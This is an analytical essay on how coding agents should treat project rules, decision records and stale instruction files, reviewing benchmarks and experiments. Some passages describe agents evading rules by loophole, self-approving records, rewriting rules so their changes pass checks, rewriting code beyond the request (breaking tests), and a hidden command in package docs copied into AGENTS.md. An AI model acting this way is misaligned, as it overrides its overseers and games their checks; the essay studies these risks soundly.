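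A more serious difficulty is that rules limit an agent's methods but not its ambition. An agent that treats rules as constraints still looks for the best way to fulfil the request, and a capable one may find a route that the wording happens to allow. If the payments library's rules forbid adding the retry package, the agent might paste the package's source code into the library and count it as the library's own. Better agents will find more of these routes. A narrow goal can also be far-reaching. Christiano thought a narrow learner could use all its ingenuity to pursue goals such as acquiring resources and influence for its user.

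A defender can reply that most of the limit on an agent comes from the request, since adding partial refunds is a task it can finish, unlike increasing revenue. Maintainers can also close loopholes, provided they can amend the rules as fast as agents find ways around them. That seems realistic for copied packages, but less so for an agent whose plans the maintainers can't follow. This premise therefore supports giving agents bounded tasks more than giving them rules, and it weakens as agents become more capable.

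### The case for judgement

When Anthropic announced its new constitution in January 2026, it said the previous version had been a list of standalone principles. It now wanted its models to understand why they should behave in certain ways, so that they could apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules.

One of the two main reasons Anthropic gives in the constitution for relying on Claude's judgement is that Claude is highly capable. People trust experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of a rigid checklist, and Anthropic wants to treat Claude the same way. Rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose.

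The second reason is that Anthropic believes training a model on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model trained on that rule might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same reasoning, a model trained to follow every project rule regardless of the result might learn that its job is to get through review. Anthropic presents its view of training as its current understanding, and its example is hypothetical, not the result of an experiment.

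Both reasons count more against building a model that has no values except compliance than against building one with good judgement that follows project rules because it understands why projects need them. In most cases, Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it could construct the relevant rules itself. Local conventions are an exception. Nobody could deduce from general principles that Django requires a final period, so an agent with good judgement has to look it up and accept the answer.

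Anthropic also says rules make the most sense when errors would do so much harm that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. The payments library's rule on dependencies arguably meets all three conditions. A malicious package could steal customers' card details, an agent might not recognise it as malicious, and an attacker could write a persuasive description of it.

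Simple targets also make faults easier to detect. If developers build a model only to follow instructions and rules, its refusal to comply is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. When a model is also meant to weigh ethical considerations, a refusal could be a fault or a sound decision, and developers have to find out which.

None of this helps with a harm that no rule mentions. Suppose a developer asks the agent to record more detail about failed refunds, and the agent writes full card numbers to a log that every employee can read. The agent has broken none of the library's four rules. The maintainers can add a fifth rule, but they can write rules only for harms that someone has thought of. Knowing that card numbers need protection would have prevented this harm, and the agent could have got that knowledge from the law, general ethics or an understanding of what the developer wanted.

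Following a rule can also do harm. Suppose the library is charging customers twice, the fix is a single line and the full tests take six hours. If the agent follows the rule and waits for the tests before committing, the double charges continue in the meantime. It can at least alert a maintainer who can waive the rule, whereas in the case of the card numbers, nothing in the rules would have prompted it to ask anyone.

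### How far the argument goes

If every reply is granted, the argument shows that an agent preparing a change for a project should treat the project's commands and prohibitions as constraints on how it fulfils the request, even when it can't see their purpose. For this conclusion to hold, people with standing must have adopted the rules and still want them, but the agent doesn't have to agree with the rules.

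The argument doesn't show that the rules should be the agent's target. Written rules cover only part of a role's standards, and an agent could follow all of them and still do poor work. The argument also applies only weakly to a developer working alone on a private copy, because there is no one else in the project for the rules to represent.

The argument also doesn't show that developers should train models to value only compliance. An agent has to recognise that pasting in a library's source code still adds a dependency if it is to follow project rules well, and that card numbers don't belong in an open log if it is to avoid harm where no rule applies. Both require an understanding of what people are trying to achieve and protect. The agent must already have that understanding, because four lines in AGENTS.md can't supply it. Developers who adopt project rules as a bounded target therefore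 still need some other way to align the model.

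## Architectural decisions, the purpose of a rule and cases no rule foresaw

An agent that knows why a project has a rule can recognise cases that the wording misses. Some of that understanding has to come with the model, but some is specific to the project, and teams write architectural decision records to preserve it.

### How a decision record works

Michael Nygard proposed the format in a Cognitect blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Decision logs already existed, according to *Architecture Decision Record* on Martin Fowler's website, but Nygard coined the name and argued for keeping the records short. He worried that a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for a puzzling decision can only accept or change it blindly. A team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything. If it reverses one blindly, it may damage something the decision protected,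 such as a requirement that nobody has tested yet.

Nygard's remedy is to write a numbered text file of one or two pages for each decision that affects things such as the project's structure, dependencies or interfaces, and to keep it in the repository with the code. The table shows the file's five parts, with an invented record that could explain the payments library's second rule, "Add no new dependency without a decision record".

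| Part | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short noun phrase | ADR 7: Review of new dependencies |
| Context | The facts and competing pressures, in neutral language | An attacker took over a date-formatting package that we used. The next version sent our payment provider's keys to an outside server, and we noticed nine days later. |
| Decision | The team's response, in full sentences | We will add no dependency until a maintainer has accepted a decision record naming the person who read the package's source code. |
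| Status | Whether the decision is in force | Accepted |
| Consequences | All the effects, including the bad ones | Less unknown code runs near customers' payment data. Small features take longer. We will sometimes write code that a package could have supplied. |

The status is "proposed" until the people concerned agree, and then "accepted". If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the old record and writes a new one. For example, if it decides that a scanning program can replace the human reader, it writes ADR 12 and marks ADR 7 as "superseded by ADR 12". The team never reuses numbers, so later developers can follow the sequence of decisions and see which ones still hold.

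An agent can easily miss a decision's status. The decision in ADR 7 would still begin "We will add no dependency" even after the team withdrew it, and Nygard's template puts the status after the decision. An agent that searches the folder for "dependency" and reads only the matching lines could obey the withdrawn decision. The sample record in *One Size Fits All?* (2026), a comparison of templates, has the status directly under the title, which is safer.

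Nygard had used the format for about three months when he wrote the post. The six to ten developers who had worked with it all said they appreciated the context. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only a few people and doesn't cover agents. *Lore* (2026) also points out that the records explain choices such as which database to use, but not the far more numerous small ones, such as how a particular function handles errors.

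### What an agent can do with a reason

"Store amounts as integer cents" is poor guidance for an agent adding support for the Japanese yen, which has no smaller unit in use. An agent given only this rule might store 500 yen as 50,000, and a payment provider that expects whole yen would then charge a hundred times the price. The Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils, so storing hundredths would lose the last digit.

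According to the library's decision record, integer cents prevent rounding errors. An agent can infer that the team wants amounts stored as a whole number of each currency's smallest unit. Some systems store every currency in hundredths, so the inference could be wrong, and the agent should mention it in the pull request.

A reason also helps an agent interpret existing code that breaks the rule. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes an instruction file that forbids importing MUI, a library of interface components, and adds that the project is actively removing it. When the rule was written, the code contained 132 imports that broke it. An agent that saw only the prohibition and the counterexamples might not know which to follow. With the explanation, it can tell that the imports are leftovers.

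However, knowing the reason for a decision does not permit an agent to depart from it. An exact decimal format would also prevent the errors, but the team chose integer cents and the rest of the code relies on them. An agent can use the context section to interpret the decision or to suggest a new record, but the old decision stands until people with the authority to replace it do so.

Most directives in agent instruction files come without a reason. Zarzycki found that 82.9% of instruction sets explain at least one directive, but only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence. Harnesses don't load decision records automatically, so the surest way for a maintainer to give an agent the reason for a rule is to state it in a sentence after the rule.

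### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how far a rule's purpose should affect its application. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word has a core of settled cases, without which nobody could communicate rules at all, and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful ones. In the penumbra, logic can't produce the answer, and a judge has to decide what the rule ought to cover in light of its social aims.

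In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules their *open texture* and gave two causes. Lawmakers don't know everything that will happen, and their aims are partly undecided. When they banned vehicles, they had cars in mind and wanted a quiet park. They had not considered whether to give up some quiet for children with electric toy cars, so they had no settled view for a judge to discover.

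Lon Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* replied to the 1958 article the same year. Fuller asked about local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that people need to know a rule's purpose even to apply it to core cases.

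Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Read literally, the rule applies only to the first man, though it was presumably meant for the second.

A defender of Hart can answer that a rule loses much of its use if everyone may set it aside whenever its purpose seems to call for something else. The park keeper would have to hear an argument from every driver with a good reason to enter. This matters more for a coding agent than for a judge, because judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and face appeals, while an agent may decide alone in a few seconds, in one of many sessions that nobody reads.

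### Why contracts have gaps

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what each receives, in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why people rarely, if ever, write one. The parties can't think of everything, and working out and drafting another clause may cost more than it is worth. Some conditions are too hard to describe clearly, or no court could verify them. The parties may also leave a matter open deliberately, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a third party decide.

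One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, although the promise looks complete without those exceptions. In agreements between people, law and culture supply such terms, so no one has to write them down.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the scores developers use to specify what an AI system should achieve. They conclude that errors in these scores are routine and largely unavoidable, and that developers should work on AI that can fill gaps as people do, by connecting an incomplete instruction with the norms and institutions around it.

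Project rules have gaps for much the same reasons. Nygard's format even allows a form of renegotiation, since a team can supersede any record when circumstances change.

It still matters who decides what to do when the rules don't cover a case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system whose reward differs from what people want may earn that reward at their expense. An agent trained mainly to complete tasks might therefore interpret unclear rules in whatever way lets it finish.

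### An urgent security fix

Suppose the payments library uses code written by its own developers to check the signature on every refund notice from the payment provider. On a Saturday night, someone publishes a way to forge signatures that this code accepts. The provider has already moved to a stronger kind of signature and offers a package that checks it. A developer asks the agent to fix the vulnerability immediately. Writing the new check by hand is a bad idea, because mistakes in cryptographic code are easy to make and hard to notice. No maintainer has replied to messages, and ADR 7 doesn't mention emergencies.

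*Literal compliance* could go wrong in two opposite ways. An agent that adds nothing and reports that it is blocked leaves the library open to forged refunds. But the rule in AGENTS.md doesn't specify who must accept the record or read the source code, so an agent could also write a decision record in a minute, mark it as accepted and install the package. That would satisfy the wording of the rule even though nobody had reviewed anything.

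An agent *acting on the recorded purpose* would conclude from ADR 7 that the team wants to keep malicious code away from payment data. The provider already handles that data, so its package seems to add little risk. The agent would read the source code, install one exact version and file a record marked as proposed. The maintainers might well approve. But attackers publish packages with names close to real ones, and an urgent security warning is a good way to make someone install one in a hurry. The agent would also be doing a review that ADR 7 assigns to a named person. Hart's second cause of open texture applies here too. The agent can learn from the record what the team feared, but not how the team would weigh that fear against a night of forged refunds, because the team never considered that choice.

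*Stopping to ask* leaves that decision to someone with the authority to make it, but it delays the work, especially if the maintainers are asleep. If agents ask about everything, maintainers may also start approving requests without reading them.

Before it stops, an agent can draft the decision record, write the code change and find out who can approve them. It shouldn't install the package yet, because installing a package can run its code on the developer's machine. The full tests can't run without the package, and the library's third rule requires them before a commit, so the change has to stay uncommitted. The agent can also suggest a stopgap that needs no new dependency, such as switching off automatic refunds until a maintainer answers.

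If the stopgap is available, asking is clearly the best of the three options because waiting does little harm. Without it, the choice is much harder. An agent that acts on the rule's purpose might do better on most such nights, but when it guesses wrong, it exposes the project to a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it has accepted. The maintainers can make the choice in advance by replacing ADR 7 with a record that includes an emergency procedure. For example, the procedure could require approval by any one maintainer in a message, with the full review due in two days. Written exceptions are already common. Zarzycki found at least one directive with a stated exception in 53.7% of instruction sets.

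### Whether agents keep to design constraints

The main evidence comes from benchmarks that use design constraints drawn from code review, where maintainers explain why they won't accept a change as it stands.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, built SWE-SHIELD from 495 issues in six projects. Language models extracted constraints from review discussions, and human annotators checked which ones were relevant to each issue, leaving 1,787 constraints. Much like a small decision record, each constraint describes a design problem, one or more solutions with the reviewers' reasons, and the conditions under which each applies.

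One Django issue concerned duplicate results from a database. The maintainers accepted an early fix, a call to `distinct()`, that passed the tests, but they reverted it after finding that it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. Almost ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark. The reason to avoid `distinct()` was in the review discussion, not in the issue or the tests.

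The researchers tested seven combinations of agent software and model. Three language models labeled each constraint as satisfied, violated or not applicable for each patch, and the majority label was used. On issues from Django and SymPy, 70–77% of patches passed the tests, but only 33–43% satisfied every applicable constraint. On the other four projects, 13–43% passed and roughly 40–50% satisfied the constraints. Across all seven combinations, 36–43% of patches violated at least one constraint. Passing the tests had almost no statistical association with satisfying the constraints, so the tests did little to reveal violations.

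In a further experiment, the agents received the relevant constraints and revised their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and for all models except GPT-5, fewer patches passed the tests after revision. Ignorance of the project's reasoning explains some of the violations, but apparently not most of them.

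These rates are approximate, because the model judges agreed with human experts in 80.8% of the cases the researchers checked. Yu and colleagues also found that some patches the projects' developers had approved didn't fully respect the constraints, so a violation doesn't always mean maintainers would reject the work.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, checked constraints with tests instead of model judges. They took requirements from review comments, found suitable places for them in 75 Python projects and introduced a bug at each. In one of the 303 tasks, exporting an unsupported type of data should cause an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. Separate tests check the error and the message. Every task also has one reference repair that fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, and another that fixes the bug and meets the constraint, which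 shows that both can be done together.

Each model attempted every task once without the constraint in its prompt and once with it.

| Model | Fixed the bug (without → with) | Share of those fixes that met the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
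| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

The runs without the constraint roughly measure how well a model fills gaps by itself. In those runs, slightly more than half of the three stronger models' working repairs met the constraint anyway. That is better than it looks, because He and colleagues selected constraints that a natural-looking repair could break. But even with the constraint in the prompt, 221 of the 644 working repairs (34.3%) violated it. The three stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that extended a fix beyond the reported case, meeting them in 46–63% of working repairs. They did better at keeping a missing value distinct from an empty one (74–82%).

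Both benchmarks tested models that had newer successors by late 2026, so the rates may have improved. Dang and colleagues note that the benchmarks also score only the finished patch and don't require agents to find the constraints themselves.

New violations are much rarer in the history of real projects. Ghimire and Damian turned 184 rules from agent instruction files into automatic checks. The rules restrict which parts of a program may import which others. They ran the checks on 7,480 later commits that changed files covered by a rule, and confirmed 5 new violations in the 1,728 commits with visible signs of agent use (0.29%) and 9 in the other 5,752 (0.16%). The difference could easily be chance, and they estimate that it would take about 54,000 commits to tell whether the two rates really differ.

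This is consistent with the benchmarks, because most commits that touch a file give no occasion to add a forbidden import, whereas the benchmark tasks involve constraints that matter to the change. Reviewers probably also stopped some violations before they reached the project's history. The rules themselves were less dependable, since 33 of the 184 were already broken when they were written.

### How little is known about decision records

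There is little direct evidence on whether coding agents obey decision records. Most research on language models and these records is about writing them. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) has models produce a decision from its context, and *GADR* (2026) extracts draft records from meeting transcripts and was tried on five real ones. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of practitioners reported using AI to generate records but insisted on human judgement for the reasoning behind the decisions.

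Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot code that departs from a recorded decision in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*. Ghimire and Damian summarise the result as good when the decision is visible in the code. The SWE-Gate results suggest that a model that can spot a violation in finished code may still introduce one while working on a different task.

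The nearest evidence on guidance is a study by Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, which Ghimire and Damian also summarise. Giving a model an architecture document made its code conform better to the intended design. But an architecture document describes the whole design, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the instructions. To separate them, researchers would have to give agents the same rule with and without its decision record, on tasks like adding the yen, where the rule's wording alone leads to the wrong code. One obstacle is that decision records are rare in open-source projects.

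## Outdated rules, actual practice and rules written by agents

Unlike a decision record, a line in AGENTS.md has no status to show whether it still holds, and it looks the same two years after someone wrote it. If it no longer matches the project's code or practice, it is a *stale rule*. To deal with one sensibly, an agent needs some idea of what makes a rule established, which could be the text, what contributors actually do, or what the maintainers would endorse if asked today.

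### Text, practice and what the maintainers would endorse

The three usually coincide. The table gives invented cases from the payments library in which they don't.

| Matter | Text | Practice | The maintainers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before a commit | Run the full tests | The full tests now take six hours, so everyone runs a ten-minute selection and leaves the rest for the night | They would endorse the practice |
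| Amounts | Store integer cents | An old reporting module still uses floating-point dollars | They would endorse the text |
| Python versions | Support Python 3.8 | The code supports it | They agreed on a call last week to drop it |

An agent that always follows the written rules would handle amounts correctly but spend six hours on every commit. One that always copies the practice would save those hours, but it might write floating-point code because it happened to open the reporting module first. Neither would find out about the Python 3.8 decision, since nobody has written it down.

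The rule the maintainers would endorse has the best claim to be the real one, because a rule gets its authority from people with standing who adopted it and still want it. But an agent can't directly observe what they would endorse. The written rule is evidence that someone once decided something. Current practice is more recent evidence, but it includes oversights, leftovers and, increasingly, the work of earlier agents. If an agent wrote refund code with floating-point amounts last month and no reviewer noticed, that code is now part of the library's practice. This suggests presuming that the written rule still holds. When the code contradicts it, the agent has reason to look further and tell someone, but not yet to drop the rule.

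How strong the presumption should be depends on how often the written rules lag behind the code and how often they are ahead of it. Cai and colleagues have some evidence that they are often ahead. Across 160 rule changes, the project files' average compliance with the updated rule was 49.14% before the change and 72.13% afterwards. An agent that copied the existing files on the day of the change would often have broken the rule the maintainers had just adopted.

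A project may also have more than one instruction file. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, each pair taken from different instruction files in the same repository. In 16.1% of the pairs, an agent would act differently depending on which section it read. Dawarich, a location-history application, specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting in AGENTS.md, but Biome in CLAUDE.md. Some differences are probably deliberate, since half of the pairs covered different parts of the repository.

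### A written standard against the code

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when written rules and existing code disagree. They wrote ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md. The same repository contained existing modules that broke either four or all ten of the rules. For instance, one rule required integer cents, but the code divided money as floating-point numbers. The agent received its tasks one at a time, and a program checked which convention each new piece of code followed.

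In all 39 trials, the agent followed the document on every contested decision. The trials covered three models in Claude Code and a second harness. Since the rules described good practice, the models might have written the same code without them, so the researchers also tested a document that required the worse practice alongside code that showed the better one. The agents still followed the document, including its instruction to calculate money in floating-point numbers.

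The researchers then compared three conditions, with ten trials in each and 3,385 scored decisions in total. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard was correct, 0% when it required the worse form, and 33% when they had no standard and only the code to learn from. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it.

That advice fits a file that is wrong about everything, as theirs was. Most real files are probably wrong in only a few lines. Suppose each line works independently, and agents act correctly where the line is correct and wrongly where it is stale. If a share *s* of the lines is stale, agents get 1 − *s* of the decisions right with the file and about 0.33 without it. Deleting the whole file then helps only if more than about two-thirds of it is stale. This treats all mistakes as equally serious, and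 a stale line about money could do more damage than ten about names. Even then, it would usually be better to delete only that line.

The 33% figure is also evidence against relying on practice alone. Those agents had good examples to follow and no text that contradicted those examples, yet they usually wrote something else.

### The stale-file experiment

Xu and Wu built on this work with 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request that described only what a new feature should do. Adding the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as whether to report progress with `print`, which writes text to the screen, or with Python's logging system. The existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file required the other. Each convention was required in some projects and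 already in use in others, so a model's bias toward one convention couldn't decide the overall result.

Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice unchanged and twice with one extra sentence in the developer's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever the documentation conflicted with the code, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply.

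Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Codex CLI followed the file in 93.9% of its choices and Claude Code in 86.4%. Both agents mostly followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time.

| Result, without → with the sentence | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
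|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 → 80 of 80 | 2 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 → 80 | 63 → 80 |

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. One reply listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", which seemed to treat the code as what needed correcting.

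Codex CLI acted on that view in 20 of its 80 runs by rewriting existing modules to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the request was only for a new feature. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In kanbanlite, for example, the agent replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

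With the sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, the rewrites stopped and every run passed its tests. The experiment doesn't show which half of the sentence caused which effect, but the request for a list of inconsistencies presumably explains why Codex CLI began to report them.

### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy, since the agent receives the file as an instruction and the code only as tool output. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is also a description phrased as a command, and its wording stays the same when the code changes. On this account, the sentence works because it is an instruction too and specifically covers disagreement between the file and the code. Claude Code's forceful preamble can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI has no such preamble and followed the file more often.

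The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the channel from that of the content. The instruction file always arrived as an instruction and the code always as tool output, yet a direct written statement might beat a set of examples wherever it came from. The earlier study gives some support for this. Claude Code and Codex CLI don't load STYLE.md by default, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, as they did the code, and they followed it over the code every time. However, the tasks in the three-way comparison apparently told agents to reread the standard, which may have given it the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open, and they hadn't planned this test in advance. Putting the same line in AGENTS.md for some runs and in CONTRIBUTING.md for others would help settle the question.

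A larger limit of the fix is that the agents had no obvious way of knowing the file was the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team had just decided to change its conventions and had written the new one down before touching the code, its repository would look much the same. Following the file would then be correct, and the added sentence would lead the agent to ignore the team's decision. The project that was removing the MUI component library was in this position, and the added sentence could lead an agent there to write another forbidden import.

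The projects were also synthetic, with uniform code. Real code is often inconsistent, so "the conventions used in the existing code" may be ambiguous. Each agent ran with only one model.

Xu and Wu suggest that model developers separate rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule to follow, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check. The distinction helps in clear cases, but "Use print()" could be either. An agent could often work out which it is from the project's history. If the line is older than the change from `print` to logging, it is probably stale. If it is newer, it is probably a decision that nobody has finished carrying out. Neither experiment tested whether agents check the history. Until there is evidence that they do, the sentence seems a good choice for a developer whose projects have neglected instruction files,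 and a poor one during a migration.

### How often people update the files

Studies seem to conflict on how often instruction files change. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories never changed after the first commit. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that most instruction files in public repositories did change, often within days, and Shanto and colleagues report similar figures.

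| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with only one recorded commit or change |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | All kinds of AI configuration files in private repositories of 27 companies | 73.8% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Three kinds of instruction file in 1,925 public repositories with at least five stars | 33–41%, depending on the kind |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 instruction files in 283 public repositories, using changes made through pull requests | 40.4% |

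Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the samples. Both public samples come from a collection of projects to which coding agents had submitted pull requests, so these projects had a reason to keep their instructions in order. Because they share this source, the two studies don't independently confirm each other. The company sample includes many projects that barely used such files. Of its 441 repositories, only 217 had any AI configuration that the researchers could validate, and the figures on change come from 196 with usable histories.

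The researchers also counted different things. The company figure covers tool settings, reusable commands and descriptions of specialised agents as well as rules. The 38 repositories with commands or specialised agents held many more files, 15.8 on average, and account for about 600 of the 1,046 files in the full sample. Each file counts once in the percentage, whether it is a rule file that someone edits every week or one of a dozen command files that nobody has any reason to edit. The company histories also end in February 2026, so a file added that January had little time to change.

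A rules file can be updated often and still contain outdated rules, because developers tend to add more text than they delete. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical commit to a CLAUDE.md adds 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every kind of file. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, the typical update deleted nothing in at least half of the AGENTS.md files. Of the developers Cai and colleagues surveyed, 77.78% said they change rules to correct AI errors, and they typically do so by adding a prohibition instead of editing an existing rule.

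None of these figures measures staleness itself. Shanto and colleagues warn that a file with few changes may still be accurate. Xu and Wu cite a more direct check, in which a program searched the instruction files of 356 public repositories and found references to deleted code in 23.0% of the repositories. Even this check would miss the line about `print`, because `print` still exists.

Active maintainers do catch outdated lines, but not at once. After the database software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the Codex CLI repository included an instruction to update a document that someone had already deleted.

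### Agents that edit their own rules

Some projects leave part of this upkeep to agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce an AGENTS.md containing an instruction for agents to update the file whenever they learn something future tasks might need.

Sharma looked at how common such edits are in the 100 repositories with the most stars on GitHub. In November 2026, 52 of them had an instruction file. Sharma read the history of these files and counted a commit as AI-written if an agent's account made it or its message named an AI co-author. By this measure, agents wrote 393 of 2,573 commits (15.3%), and 33 of the 52 projects had at least one such commit.

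The true share is probably higher, because many developers don't declare an agent's help. One project accounted for 101 of the 393 commits. Without it, agents wrote 6% of the commits in the final three months of 2025, 8–12% in each quarter up to September 2026, and 22% in October and November. Part of the rise could come from more tools labelling their commits. Claude Code adds a co-author line by default, which may be one reason Claude is credited with 196 of the other 292 commits. The count also doesn't show who asked for an edit, whether anyone reviewed it, or whether it changed a rule or just a file path.

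An agent that can rewrite a rule whenever the rule gets in its way is not bound by it. Suppose the agent in the payments library wants to add the retry package, and in the same pull request it changes "Add no new dependency without a decision record" to "Add no new *large* dependency without a decision record". A program that checks the finished work against the edited rules file finds no violation. In the earlier formula, the agent chooses among the courses of action that satisfy every rule, so if it can also rewrite the rules, and the check uses the new text, it can make any action comply. Reviewers can prevent this by judging each change against the rules in force when the task began.

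A rule that an agent drafted can bind the agent as firmly as any other, provided that someone with the authority to do so adopted it and the agent can't change it on its own. Similarly, lawyers draft contracts that bind their own firms, and legislators adopt bills that other people wrote.

Agents can also influence later sessions through the rules they write, and this slower influence is harder to guard against. For example, an agent might see `print` in two old modules, conclude that this is the convention and add it to AGENTS.md. If a busy maintainer approves the line, every later session receives that guess as an instruction, and the experiments suggest that later agents will follow it even where most of the code uses logging. An attack could work the same way. A command hidden in an outside package's documentation reaches the agent as low-priority tool output, but if the agent copies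 it into AGENTS.md as advice for future tasks, later agents receive it with the priority of an instruction.

### The case for edits under human review

Forbidding agents to edit the files would prevent both problems, but it would leave outdated rules in place. People are often slow to notice these rules, whereas Claude Code noticed the conflict in 79 of 80 runs while working on something else. Xu and Wu recommend that teams use agents' reports of such conflicts to correct their files. But a report in a final reply is easy to ignore and isn't carried into the next session, while a proposed edit stays open until someone accepts or rejects it.

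Agents are also well placed to correct rules on time. An agent that moves a project from `print` to logging has the old rule in its prompt and has just made it outdated. If it proposes the new wording along with the code, no later session has to work out whether the rule or the code is current. Many projects already update rules and code together, at least for CLAUDE.md files. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, 65.2% of changes to these files came in the same pull request as changes to code.

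Review protects the project only if the agent follows the old rules until someone with the authority to change them approves the new ones. Ideally, that person isn't the one running the agent, because a user who finds a rule inconvenient also has a motive to loosen it. Many projects can't separate the two roles. The typical instruction file in Shanto and colleagues' sample had only one author, and on average a single person made 96% of the recorded changes to an AGENTS.md. In such a project, review can catch the agent's mistakes, but there is no second person to catch the user's.

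Reviewers also don't need to treat every edit alike. If an agent moves the payments library's rounding helper, it can correct the path in AGENTS.md in the same pull request, and anyone can check that the new path is right. Exempting small packages from the dependency rule would change what contributors may do, so the agent should propose that in a separate pull request, give its reasons, and write the retry code by hand in the meantime.

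## How often agents follow project rules

An agent can do what a project rule requires without following the rule. If the agent working on the payments library stores refunds as integer cents, it may be acting on the rule in AGENTS.md, or it may have learned the habit from public payment code in its training data. The code looks the same either way, and the maintainers may not mind as long as the amounts are right. But if the agent complied mostly because its habits happened to match the rules, its compliance rate will be a poor guide to what it does when the maintainers write a rule that goes against those habits.

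### Rules that go against an agent's habits

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate the two. They gave nine models coding tasks with a particular rule withheld. If at least five models broke the rule, the researchers labelled it *against-prior*, meaning it opposes what models do by default. This test labelled 287 of the 642 rules in their library. For most of the others, they relied on earlier annotations.

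They then calculated two rates for each agent *a*. Accuracy covers every rule that received a verdict:

$$\text{Acc}(a) = \frac{\sum_{(i,r)\in E_a} z_{a,i,r}}{|E_a|}$$

Against-prior accuracy covers only the rules in the against-prior set *P*:

$$\text{AP-Acc}(a) = \frac{\sum_{(i,r)\in E_a,\; r\in P} z_{a,i,r}}{|\{(i,r)\in E_a : r\in P\}|}$$

*E<sub>a</sub>* contains each pair of a task *i* and a rule *r* on which the agent passed or failed, so it leaves out rules that didn't apply. The value of *z* is 1 if the agent followed the rule in that task and 0 if it broke the rule.

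Suppose a project has ten rules, all of which apply to a task. Six match the agents' habits and four go against them.

| Invented agent | Satisfied, of the 6 that match | Satisfied, of the 4 that don't | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 80% | 50% |
| B | 5 | 3 | 80% | 75% |
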